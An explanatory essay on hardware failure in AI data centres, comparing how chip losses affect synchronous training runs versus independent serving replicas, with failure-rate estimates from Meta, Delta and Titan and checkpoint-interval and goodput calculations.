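# Why AI training clusters are more fragile than inference fleets when hardware fails and cannot be replaced

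## What training and serving a model require of the hardware

A large language model is a neural network, a program that takes in text and uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute which fragment of text should come next. A developer finds good values for the weights by training the model, running vast amounts of text through the network and adjusting the weights slightly after each portion. Once the weights are good enough, the developer freezes them. Running the finished model to answer requests is called serving, or inference.

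*LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for recovering from failures in serving, notes that serving hardware suffers the same faults as training hardware because it is the same hardware. The chips depend on one another differently in the two uses. Training usually ties thousands of chips into a single job that advances only when all of them do. To serve a model, an operator divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model, and the groups answer requests separately. One dead chip can therefore stop a whole training run but only a small part of a serving fleet. An operator with a supplier can replace the chip, but without one the stock shrinks with each failure, and training and serving decline in different ways.

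### From the chip to the cluster

Here, "chip" means an AI accelerator, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, attached to fast memory. Chips must work in groups when a model is too large to fit in one chip's memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models it trained, describes a model with 405 billion weights and NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone requires more than ten chips. Training requires far more chips, because they must also hold corrections to the weights and other working values.

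In Meta's cluster, each server holds two ordinary processors and eight chips joined by fast direct links. Two servers fill a rack and share a network switch. A pod has 192 racks, or 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000 chips. The largest Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 of them.

The delay between chips in such a network grows with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta cluster that spans several buildings. The delay between racks in the same zone of a building is 7 times as long as the delay within a rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Engineers therefore put the chips that exchange the most data closest together, and a working chip that is too far from the others is not always a good substitute for a failed one.

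Newer hardware packs more chips into the tightly linked unit. In the GB200 design that NVIDIA (2025) documents, each rack holds 18 trays of four chips, and direct links join all 72 chips. Eight racks form the building block of a cluster, which can extend to 128 racks (9,216 chips) or more. Each rack also contains nine trays of link switches and eight power shelves. The chips cannot work without these parts, or without host processors, network cards, cables and cooling.

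### One step of training

Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so nobody can run the steps side by side. A step goes like this:

1. The chips take a batch of text. For most of the Llama 3 run a batch was about 16 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the network layer by layer, and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next.
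3. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers and compute the gradient: for every weight, how a small change in it would alter the error.
4. Groups of chips that worked on different parts of the batch combine their gradients in an operation known as an all-reduce, which leaves each group with the result it needs.
5. An algorithm called the optimiser uses the combined gradient to update the weights, and the next step begins.

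In tests by Salpekar and colleagues, an ordinary training step took about 20 seconds on average. The largest test used about 98,000 chips. Llama 3's training schedule had 1.2 million steps.

Engineers divide this work among chips in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each training replica, a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model, its own share of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices between chips, which have to combine their partial results within each layer. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different chips, and each passes its output to the next. In mixture-of-experts models, only a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, process any given token. Expert parallelism spreads these experts over many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the right ones.

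In the main configuration for training Llama 3, Meta split each matrix 8 ways and the layers 16 ways, so each training replica used 128 chips. With 128 replicas, the run used 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Each replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. To train on very long texts, Meta also split each text 16 ways, which increased each replica to 2,048 chips and reduced the number of replicas to eight.

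If one chip fails, its replica cannot finish the layer, because no other chip in that replica holds the same slice of certain matrices. The chips with later layers then get no input. The other replicas complete their own forward and backward passes, then stop at the all-reduce. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the combined gradient as the average of N partial gradients, ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N, one from each replica. Ordinary synchronous training cannot complete the sum if any term is missing.

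Mathematically, the surviving replicas could average the N − 1 gradients they have, as if the batch were slightly smaller, but there are obstacles, mostly in the engineering. Salpekar and colleagues explain that communication libraries typically need the full list of participants at start-up and cannot drop one midway, so every chip has to reconnect and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Llama 3's form of data parallelism also divides the optimiser's working values among the replicas to save memory, so when a chip dies, its portion is lost and has to be restored from the checkpoint. Newer methods get round these obstacles but have drawbacks, and they are not yet the usual practice.

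Even a chip that still works but runs slowly delays every other chip at each exchange of data. Meta found these stragglers hard to detect because they look like slow communication. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training runs, reports that healthy chips stay reserved and idle while engineers look for the faulty component.

### One request to a served model

A request to a finished model takes a much shorter path. A router sends it to one serving replica, which *Cascade* (2026) calls an "instance" and defines as the smallest unit of hardware that holds a complete copy of the model's weights and answers requests. In the prefill phase, the replica runs the whole prompt through the network in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, it generates the rest one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and all earlier tokens.

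*FailSafe* (2025) explains that serving systems store intermediate results for the tokens they have already processed instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store, called the key-value cache, sits in the memory of the chips doing the work and grows with the length of the text. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) notes that each decode step has to read the whole cache, so memory speed rather than computing speed limits decoding.

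None of these steps requires a second replica. The weights do not change, so replicas have no gradients to exchange and do not need to be kept in sync. The cache is used only for the current request, or at most for later requests that begin with the same text. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls replication the most straightforward way to serve more users. Each replica is an identical copy of the model that handles requests independently.

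If a replica fails, its cache is lost, but the prompt and the tokens generated so far need not be. In the default arrangement that Cao and colleagues describe, another replica takes that text, runs the prefill again and continues generating. The affected users wait longer, and so do other users, because the remaining replicas have more traffic.

Replicas are independent of one another, but the chips within a replica depend on one another as tightly as in training. Cao and colleagues treat the failure of any one chip as the loss of the whole replica. That loss is small when a replica has eight chips, but significant for some operators, whose replicas span far more. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, so an answer needs a working replica from each pool, though it can be any replica in that pool.

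### Systems that need every part and systems that need enough parts

Reliability engineers have standard models for this contrast. A series system works only if every component works. A k-out-of-n system works as long as any k of its n components do, so a series system is the case k = n. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a NIST handbook chapter that writes r for k, gives the rules for both, assuming that components fail independently. A series system's reliability is the product of its components' reliabilities, and its failure rate is the sum of their failure rates. If the components are identical and each works with probability p, a series system has reliability pⁿ, and a k-out-of-n system's reliability is the sum of the binomial probabilities that exactly k components work, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n.

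NIST applies the formulas to the survival of parts that nobody repairs, but the same arithmetic holds for repaired parts if p is the share of time that each one is up. Take 1,000 units, each up 99.9% of the time. All of them are up together for 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%. Average capacity is still 99.9%, because on average a single unit is down. Relaxing the requirement a little changes the result a great deal:

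| Units that must be up, out of 1,000 | Share of time this holds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 999 | 73.6% |
| 998 | 92.0% |
| 995 | 99.94% |

Adding units makes only the series system less available. With 16,384 units that each work 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once less than one ten-millionth of the time, but average capacity is still 99.9%.

Despite these figures, training runs can make progress most of the time, because a sensible operator keeps spare servers, restarts the job on one of them and repairs the broken machine later. Meta reports more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3. With five spares, a job that needs 1,000 units has enough of them 99.94% of the time, but it still has to stop and restart at every failure. Because the chips' failure rates add up, the job's mean time between failures is the per-chip figure divided by the number of chips. If a chip causes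 a stop once in 50,000 hours on average, a little under six years, a job on 1,000 such chips stops every 50 hours, and a job on 16,384 stops every three hours, which is roughly what Meta saw.

The assumption of independence is also only roughly true. A crashed server takes down eight chips at once, and a failed switch or power supply may take down more. This grouping helps the series system. If the 1,000 chips always failed in whole servers of eight, with each chip still up 99.9% of the time, there would be only 125 independent units, and they would all be up together 88% of the time. The serving fleet would keep the same average capacity but lose it eight chips at a time. A fault in the building's power or cooling can stop both training and serving completely, however many replicas the building holds.

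### Interruptions and permanent losses

So far, "failure" has referred to both interruptions and permanent losses. An interruption is any event that stops a job, whether or not the hardware works again afterwards. A permanent loss is the loss of a chip that no reset or available repair can return to use. Every permanent loss in a running synchronous job also causes an interruption, but many interruptions involve no permanent loss.

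Salpekar and colleagues describe some of the interruptions to a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips. Software bugs, maintenance and faults in the servers' operating system all stopped the job, though a reboot usually cleared the operating system faults. Another 37 interruptions came from corrupted calculations, which engineers traced to seven servers. Counting each of those 37 as a dead server would overstate the losses about fivefold, and even the seven may have been repairable. A count of interruptions shows how much time a training run loses, but it is a poor measure of how fast the stock of chips is shrinking, which needs separate evidence.

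For most operators the difference mainly affects cost, since replacements eventually arrive. It becomes decisive for an isolated project, which here means one that keeps its buildings, power and staff but gets no new chips or parts. The project starts with its working chips, any spares, its software, its training data and the weights of its finished models. Its staff can reboot machines, rearrange the network and move good parts between servers, but they cannot order a memory module, switch or power supply.

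Whether a failure counts as a permanent loss depends on which repairs are available, so isolation makes more failures permanent. An operator with a supplier can routinely replace a dead power supply, but once an isolated project has used its last spare, the same fault can leave working chips unusable. Attrition is the decline of the stock through losses that nobody replaces. Under attrition, p no longer stays at 99.9% but falls year after year.

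Suppose that 5% of the chips have failed permanently, grouped so that they take few healthy chips out of use. The project can still serve at close to 95% of its original capacity. How long it can keep serving depends on k, the number of replicas it needs, which can be very low if the project accepts slow service for a few users. A training job laid out for all the original chips can no longer run, but the staff can lay out a new job for the remaining chips, with fewer replicas, a smaller model or a longer schedule. The series model describes the chips inside one job at one time, so it shows that attrition will end that job. Whether attrition also ends training depends on how small and slow a run the project would accept.

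## Estimating how often chips fail, and how many are lost for good

To plan for years without a supplier, an isolated project needs to know how often its training runs will stop unexpectedly and how quickly it will permanently lose chips. Both rates are measured per chip-year, meaning one chip in service for one year. Each rate is the number of unexpected interruptions, or of permanent losses, divided by the number of chips times the number of years.

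Interruption and loss rates are both measured per chip per year, so they are easy to confuse. Published interruption rates for large jobs mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3, while the few counts of replaced chips on recent hardware give rates below 0.01. With an interruption rate of 0.17 and a loss rate of 0.005, a job running on 10,000 chips stops about 1,700 times a year, or once every five hours, and 50 chips fail permanently. A planner who mistakes the interruption rate for the loss rate expects half the chips to be gone in about four years, when 98% would still work. The opposite mistake leads the planner to expect one stop a week and save far too few checkpoints.

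### How often a training run stops

The most quoted figures come from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47, for firmware upgrades and changes to settings or data, and the other 419 were unexpected. The run used 16,384 H100s for 16,384 × 54/365 ≈ 2,424 chip-years, so the rate was 419/2,424 ≈ 0.17 unexpected interruptions per chip-year. The chips did not cause all 419, which include 54 software bugs, 35 faults in network switches or cables and 32 cases of unplanned server maintenance.

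Meta attributed 148 interruptions to a "faulty GPU" and 72 to the chips' HBM3, the fast memory mounted beside the processor. The paper lists the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but the counts in its table add up to 419, so the correct share is 35%. The paper's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions has the same error. According to the counts, GPU problems caused 268 interruptions, or 64%.

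The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year for AI chips comes from the two largest of these categories: (148 + 72)/2,424 ≈ 0.09. This is a rate of interruptions, because Meta's table classifies what stopped the job and doesn't show what happened to the chip. A chip that hung and worked again after a reset could count as a faulty GPU just as a burnt-out one would, and a chip that caused trouble three times could be counted three times. The number of dead chips also can't be inferred from the three times Meta's staff had to intervene significantly during the 54 days, because automatic tools can swap out a server with a dead chip as easily as they can restart a healthy one. The rate of deaths could in principle exceed 9%, since some chips may have died in spare servers without stopping anything.

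Meta's later job on about 32,000 chips had fewer interruptions per chip. Salpekar and colleagues report an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and they attribute 78% of them to hardware. With eight chips to a server, that average is 2.3 × 365/8,000, or about 0.10 interruptions per chip-year. Their table lists 678 interruptions, of which 155 came from HBM3 memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation, together 30% of the total. The calculation that gives 9% for Llama 3 therefore gives about 3% for this job.

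Part of that drop may come from how the failures were categorized. The 2026 table attributes 122 interruptions to "PCIe devices", the components that plug into a server's internal data bus. Some of these were storage drives with a firmware bug, and others were GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors. Even if all 122 had been GPUs, the rate would be only 5%. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in compute faults to earlier work on particular failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a chip lowers the job's interruption rate, but it also removes the chip from the job. An operator with a supplier can be strict about this because it can replace the chips. For a project without a supplier, a falling interruption rate might partly reflect chips that its own staff have taken out of use.

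In the same paper, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, or 0.29 per chip-year, which does not fit their other figures. At the rate they report for the 32,000-chip job, 100,000 chips would have one failure every 50 minutes. A larger cluster has more network layers that can fail, but the gap is nearly threefold and greatly affects estimates of how a very large run would fare.

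Older Meta hardware shows a similar spread. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s, the NVIDIA generation before the H100. Its failure rate counts jobs on more than 128 chips that ended when a server failed, or that failed within minutes of a critical hardware alarm. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34, or about 0.30 and 0.11 per chip-year.

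Failure rates varied widely around these averages. On the larger cluster, the monthly average at its worst was about seven times its level in quiet periods, often for reasons that had little to do with worn hardware. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in one period, and in another a handful of servers had repeated faults in their network links. The failure rate also tended to rise when staff added a new automatic health check, because they could now see a problem that had probably existed already. An interruption rate therefore reflects the software and the monitoring as well as the chips.

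Reports on smaller training runs give rougher figures. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on training an open model with 65 billion weights, mentions hardware trouble "almost every week" on 480 chips, or roughly 0.1 incidents per chip-year. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites two earlier cases. BLOOM, trained on 384 chips, had one or two GPU failures a week. Meta's OPT, trained on 992 A100s, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks.

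| Job or cluster | Chips | What the count covers | Rate per chip-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | All interruptions | About 1.0 |
| Meta research cluster, larger | About 16,000 | Failures tied to infrastructure | 0.30 |
| BLOOM | 384 | GPU failures | 0.14–0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | All unexpected interruptions | 0.17 |
| Meta research cluster, smaller | About 8,000 | Failures tied to infrastructure | 0.11 |
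| K2 | 480 | Hardware trouble | About 0.1 |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | All interruptions | 0.10 |

The counts cover different things, and OPT's covers only two weeks. Still, 0.1 to 0.3 interruptions per chip-year is a reasonable range for a competent team with settled hardware. An isolated project's rate might start near the bottom of that range, because its software would stop changing, and then rise as its parts age.

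### How many chips operators replace

There is much less evidence on dead chips, because most studies use error logs. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Papka, Gropp and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from 10,693 A100s on three supercomputers, covering more than 7,700 chip-years. That was enough data to compare memory error rates across the machines. However, logged errors are weaker evidence of dead chips than interruptions are, because many errors don't interrupt anything.

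*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports both errors and replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It covers 895 days of records for Delta's 448 A100s and 146 days for its 608 H100s. The A100s produced 14,821 errors of kinds the study classes as critical, or more than 13 per chip-year. In the same period the operators replaced four A100s, all of which had failed to boot. The H100s produced 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two of the chips because of memory faults.

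That is 4 permanent losses in 1,098 chip-years for the A100s and 2 in 243 for the H100s, or about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. At the H100 rate, Llama 3's 54-day run would have permanently lost about 20 chips, roughly one for every 11 interruptions that Meta attributed to a faulty GPU or its memory.

The way these chips handle memory faults helps explain the gap. An ordinary error-correcting code repairs a single flipped bit. When two bits in the same word are wrong, the code can detect the error but not repair it, and the program using that memory usually crashes. The chip then marks the faulty row of memory and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. If it has no suitable spare, it can still confine the damage by ending the affected program and retiring the faulty page of memory, while everything else keeps running. On Delta's H100s, remapping to a spare row dealt with 59% of uncorrectable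 memory errors and confinement with another 33%. Each such error can stop a training run, but the chip remained usable after more than nine in ten of them.

For an isolated project, the spare rows are a small, finite stock of parts built into the chip. Both the A100 and the H100 allow up to 512 remappings, although the H100s in Delta have 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s only 40. Cui and colleagues recorded eight failed remappings on the H100s, which they interpret as chips running out of spare rows, and none on the A100s over a much longer period. Uncorrectable memory errors were also 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100s, at about one every 10 years compared with one every 32. Most of that difference disappears when measured per gigabyte, so the researchers attribute it mainly to the H100s' larger memory.

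Other parts of the H100 did better. The A100s logged 3,857 errors in a small on-board processor that takes over tasks from the driver software, while the H100s logged three. Nearly all of the A100 errors left the chip unusable until someone reset it. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better drivers and packaging. A newer chip thus seems likely to cause fewer stops of one kind and more of another, so it is hard to predict whether the next generation will last longer overall.

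The replacement rates are based on six permanent chip failures in 1,341 chip-years. If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 1.0% a year. For the H100s alone, which had only two of those failures, the interval is 0.1% to 3%.

The rate could also differ elsewhere. Delta's A100s averaged 51% utilisation and its H100s 41%, and none of the records extends beyond two and a half years. Both facts would make the rate too low for a fleet that runs heavily for a decade. On the other hand, Delta's staff replace chips that repeatedly fail to remap their memory. A project without a supplier could keep such a chip and use it where a crash does little harm, such as answering requests that another chip can repeat.

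Cui and colleagues also found that a few bad chips produced most of the errors. Excluding the chips with the most errors of each type roughly tripled the average time between errors on a server. Similarly, just seven servers caused the corrupted calculations on Meta's 32,000-chip job. An isolated project could therefore avoid many interruptions with the one-time loss of a few chips.

### Six years of Titan

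No public record for current AI chips is long enough to show how they age. The best substitute is Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed the histories of its 18,688 GPUs over about six productive years, more than 100,000 chip-years in all. (The public record of the dataset says 100,000 hours, which must be a slip, since 18,688 chips running for six years make 112,000 chip-years.)

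Titan seemed reliable for its first few years, but that record gave its operators little indication of the failures that followed. As the machine was entering its third year, project director Buddy Bland told The Next Platform that early fears, including that its GPUs would fail in large numbers, had proved unfounded. Then, in 2016, GPUs began to fail because silver sulphide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the research.

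The researchers distinguished between GPUs that "fell off the bus", meaning the rest of the computer could no longer reach them, and GPUs that had a double-bit memory error. A later cleaned version of the data reportedly contains 1,127 first failures of one kind and 3,093 of the other among 19,319 units, including replacements. That would be 4,220 failures in a little over 100,000 chip-years, or about 4% a year.

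This 4% is closer to a permanent-loss rate than any figure from Llama 3, but it is not quite one. The dataset has separate fields for failures and dead units, so some GPUs may have returned to service after a first failure. Titan's GPUs also came from a generation that could not remap faulty rows, so a memory error that retired a chip then might not retire one now. Both points suggest that 4% overestimates permanent losses in a modern fleet.

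Repairs have the opposite effect. Titan's operators did three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Without a manufacturer to supply reworked boards, more GPUs would presumably have failed. Many of them failed because a resistor corroded, a cheap part on a board whose processor may have been sound. A project with good electronics technicians and suitable spare resistors might have saved some of those boards, but without them it would have had to write the GPUs off.

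GATE, an economic model of AI automation, reportedly uses a figure of 30% a year from the same study. This cannot be the average loss rate, because over 100,000 chip-years it would mean 30,000 dead GPUs, enough to replace every GPU in Titan one and a half times and more than the total number of units in the cleaned data. The figure might describe the worst months of the corrosion problem. It might also be reasonable as economic depreciation, since old chips lose value when better ones go on sale. But an isolated project cannot buy better chips, so the value of its old ones depends only on what they can still compute.

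### Claims about how long chips last

Public arguments about chip lifetimes rely on weaker evidence. A widely repeated estimate from an unnamed data-centre architect is that AI chips last one to three years. If that meant the chips physically failed, operators would have to replace at least a third of them each year. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that Summit, Oak Ridge's successor to Titan, ran more than 27,000 NVIDIA V100 chips from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that the laboratory bought another 27,000. That absence cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, but losses on the scale of the architect's estimate would have been hard to miss. Titan's record is a stronger reason to reject the estimate, at least as an average for data-centre GPUs.

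Goedecke also repeats an online forum commenter's claim that fewer than 20% of the GPUs in a university cluster had failed in six years, which would be less than 4% a year. The claim is unverified and doesn't include the number of chips, though it is in line with the Titan figure.

Google has reportedly kept some of its TPUs busy for seven or eight years, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has reportedly made a similar point about its A100s. These claims show that some chips last that long, which matters to a project that hopes to be serving models in its eighth year. But calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many chips the company installed at the start and how many it has since scrapped. A fleet that had lost half its chips could still contain thousands of eight-year-old ones in full use.

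The same goes for reports that customers have returned Blackwell hardware, the generation after the H100. A customer may return a rack because of a leaking coolant pipe or a bad cable, and problems in a new design's first months are weak evidence of how it will perform in its fifth year. Calculating a useful figure would require the number of units shipped, the reason for each return and the share the manufacturer could repair.

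### Age, heat and workload

Engineers often expect hardware failures to follow a bathtub-shaped curve, in which the failure rate starts high as defective units fail, stays flat for a long time, then rises as parts wear out. The evidence loosely fits this. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained in Spain, says that using a brand-new cluster made faulty GPUs more likely. Delta's eight failed remappings on H100s also came early in the machine's life. The 0.8% replacement rate for those H100s covers less than five months, so early defects may have inflated it.

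The evidence that failure rates can rise late in a machine's life comes from Titan. If nearly all of its failures occurred in the second half of its six productive years, the rate in those years would have been about 8%, twice the average. This timing is inferred from the date when the corrosion began, and corrosion of one resistor is a design flaw rather than the general ageing of silicon. But the next machine will also have parts that nobody has yet run for ten years. An isolated project should probably expect at least one surprise of this kind, and should not assume that the failure rate of its first few years will last.

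Training may wear chips out faster than serving does, though the evidence is indirect. On Titan, GPU failures correlated strongly with how much the scheduler used a GPU and how well it was cooled. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and GPUs higher up failed sooner. On Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that staff swapped GPUs about three times as often on the cluster with the larger language-model jobs as on the one used mainly for computer vision. They suggest the heavier work may be the reason. But both clusters mainly ran training and other research jobs, so the comparison is between heavier and lighter use rather than between training and serving.

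Synchronised training may also damage chips through repeated heating and cooling. When thousands of chips pause together for a checkpoint or an exchange of data and then resume, their power use falls and rises in unison. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts during the Llama 3 run and described them as a problem for the power grid, but did not link them to damaged chips. A link is plausible because chips expand and contract as they heat and cool, and Cui and colleagues list this thermal cycling among the causes of the failed contacts that can make a GPU fall off the bus. It is unclear how much of that damage comes from pauses of a few seconds and how much from servers cooling down between jobs. Serving fleets also go through cycles as traffic rises and falls during the day.

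None of these studies compares identical chips on training and on serving in the same building. The Titan results suggest that load and temperature matter more than whether the chips are training or serving, so a serving fleet at full load might wear almost as quickly as a training cluster. An isolated project could reduce wear on its serving fleet by lowering the chips' clock speeds, keeping the hottest positions empty and holding some chips in reserve. Users would notice only slower answers, but the same measures would lengthen a training run that may already take months.

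### Low, middle and high rates of permanent loss

The highest rate of permanent loss that the evidence supports is almost twenty times the lowest. These rates count only chips that permanently fail themselves, and exclude working chips that become unusable because something near them has failed.

| Case | Permanent losses per chip-year | First-year losses from 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | About 50 |
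| Middle | 2% | About 200 |
| High | 9% | About 900 |

The low rate is close to Delta's, where six replacements in 1,341 chip-years give 0.45% a year. It would suit a project that has already weeded out early defects and runs well-cooled chips under moderate load. It assumes no serious wear-out, and the Delta records are too short to support that beyond about the third year.

The middle rate is a judgement. It is four times the low rate because an isolated project would work its chips harder and for longer than Delta's operators did, and would have no manufacturer to repair boards. It is about half of Titan's 4% because that figure includes a specific design flaw and probably some GPUs that recovered. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, HBM3 and compute interruptions were equal to about 3% of the chips a year. The middle rate would fit that job only if about two-thirds of those interruptions each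 involved a different chip failing permanently, which is a larger share than Delta's experience suggests. For chips in their first years, the middle rate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The high rate of 9% is what the Llama 3 figures would imply if every interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory had permanently disabled a different chip. It is also slightly above the 8% that Titan may have suffered in its later years. The rate is pessimistic as an average from the first day, but believable for an ageing fleet. Titan's operators could still get their boards reworked, so a project with a similar defect and no way to repair it could lose chips even faster than this for several years.

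## Calculating what failures cost a synchronous training run

Even an interruption that a reboot would clear stops every chip in a synchronous job. The run loses the time until the chips are doing new work again, which can be more than 10 minutes on a very large cluster. At the interruption rates operators report, these losses add up to a few per cent of a run on 10,000 chips. On 100,000 chips, they could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half of the run, depending on which of Meta's failure rates applies.

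### From the failure to the next useful step

Suppose that one chip out of 98,000 fails during a backward pass. The chips that need its results wait for them, and soon the whole job stalls. Software on the healthy chips can't easily distinguish a failed chip from a slow one, so it waits until a time limit expires. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives that limit as 30 or 60 minutes for NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between chips. ByteDance's system checks the hardware directly, every 10 seconds for chips and every 30 for network links, so it detects a lost chip or a dead link within a minute.

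The operator then has to find the chip that caused the hang. Kokolis and colleagues warn that the chip reporting the time-out may be healthy, while the one at fault never joined the exchange, perhaps because it was still waiting for data. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta tool that records which exchanges each chip has joined, then traces a hang to the exchange blocking all the others and the chips holding up that exchange. An analysis takes less than five seconds even on 32,000 chips. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs on smaller jobs, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. At ByteDance, failures with clear error messages took 2 to 15 minutes to trace, but engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a single hang by hand.

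Next, the operator replaces the bad server. At Meta this takes up to five minutes if the job releases all its chips and requests a new set from the scheduler, and much less if a few spare servers are standing by. ByteDance models simultaneous failures to decide how many spares to keep, and a job on 1,024 servers needs only four. The pool can be that small because ByteDance refills it after each failure. An isolated project could refill it only with servers that its own staff got working again.

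All the chips, old and new, then have to rebuild their connections, and this is the step that slows down most as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many chips took nearly twelve times as long. They were using a version of NCCL that Meta had already modified to start faster. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on quicker recovery, cites a case where connecting only 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds.

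Starting the training software, checking the servers and loading the checkpoint take about as long on a large cluster as on a small one. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and queue up data again. Together, replacement, reconnection, loading and the first step take up to 10 minutes on 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues caution that some of these times vary a lot and that they could not afford to repeat the largest tests.

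The 10 minutes don't seem to include detecting the fault or repeating lost work. A restarted model resumes from the last checkpoint, so the chips must redo every step since then. Meta's system for 100,000 chips writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A job that relied on those checkpoints would lose an average of about 17 minutes of work per failure, more than all the other delays combined. Meta's design usually avoids this by copying the state from a surviving replica, but an ordinary synchronous job has to save more often.

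### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost at each failure but take time themselves. The best compromise depends on the job's mean time between failures. For N chips that each cause r interruptions per minute on average, this is

M = 1/(N·r) minutes.

Kokolis and colleagues found that this rule fits their records well for jobs on more than about 32 chips. On average, their 1,024-chip jobs failed every 7.9 hours and their eight-chip jobs every 47.7 days.

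Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, write the time lost per failure as

lost time = (M/T)·C + T/2 + R.

Here T is the time between checkpoints, C is how long the chips stand still while saving one, and R is the recovery time. Between two failures the job saves M/T checkpoints, each of which costs C. The failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the chips repeat T/2 of work. The lost time is shortest when

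T = √(2·C·M).

This is known as the Young–Daly interval, after John Young and John Daly, who published versions of it in 1974 and 2006. At this interval, saving checkpoints takes as much time as repeating lost work, and together they take up a share √(2C/M) of the run. Recovery time R adds to this total but does not affect the choice of T.

With a failure every 18 minutes and a 30-second pause for each checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is a little over four minutes, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work take up about 24% of the time. If the pause is one second, the best interval falls to 46 seconds and the loss to about 4%. C covers only the pause, because the chips can go on training while their servers write the data to storage, which may take minutes.

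Choosing the wrong checkpoint interval wastes computing time even on a smaller cluster. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that a 16,000-chip job on Meta's larger research cluster would be productive 70% of the time if it saved every hour, and 93% if it saved every five minutes without pausing training.

ByteDance has almost eliminated the pause for saving checkpoints. Its servers copy the training state into their own main memory and a partner server's, using moments in each step when the network is idle. In tests on up to 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every step, pausing the chips for at most 0.04 seconds each time, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a widely used older method. This slowed training by less than 0.9%. Copies in memory disappear in a power cut, so a project with an unreliable power supply would still need regular copies on disk. For ordinary chip failures,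 however, a good team can reduce the repeated work to a step or so, and most of the lost time is then spent on recovery.

### The productive share of a run on 100,000 chips

Goodput is the share of a job's chip time spent on useful work. Salpekar and colleagues calculate it for 100,000 chips by assuming a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to recover from each one. That leaves 8 productive minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

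In general terms, this calculation is 1 − R/M, where R is the time lost to each failure and M is the average time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues use a similar formula and note that it holds only when R is much smaller than M, which is not the case here because R is 10 minutes and M is 18. The formula counts the full 10 minutes for every failure, but if failures happen at random, some will happen while the job is already recovering. If a second failure happens four minutes into a recovery, the 10 minutes start again, so the two failures take up 14 minutes in total instead of 20.

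Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, derive a formula that allows for this. If failures are random and the job detects them at once, the expected time to complete an amount of work w and save it is

E = e^(R/M) · M · (e^((w+C)/M) − 1).

When checkpoints are very frequent and take almost no time, this reduces to E = w·e^(R/M). Goodput is the useful work divided by the time it takes, so it equals e^(−R/M). With Meta's figures, goodput is e^(−10/18), or 57%.

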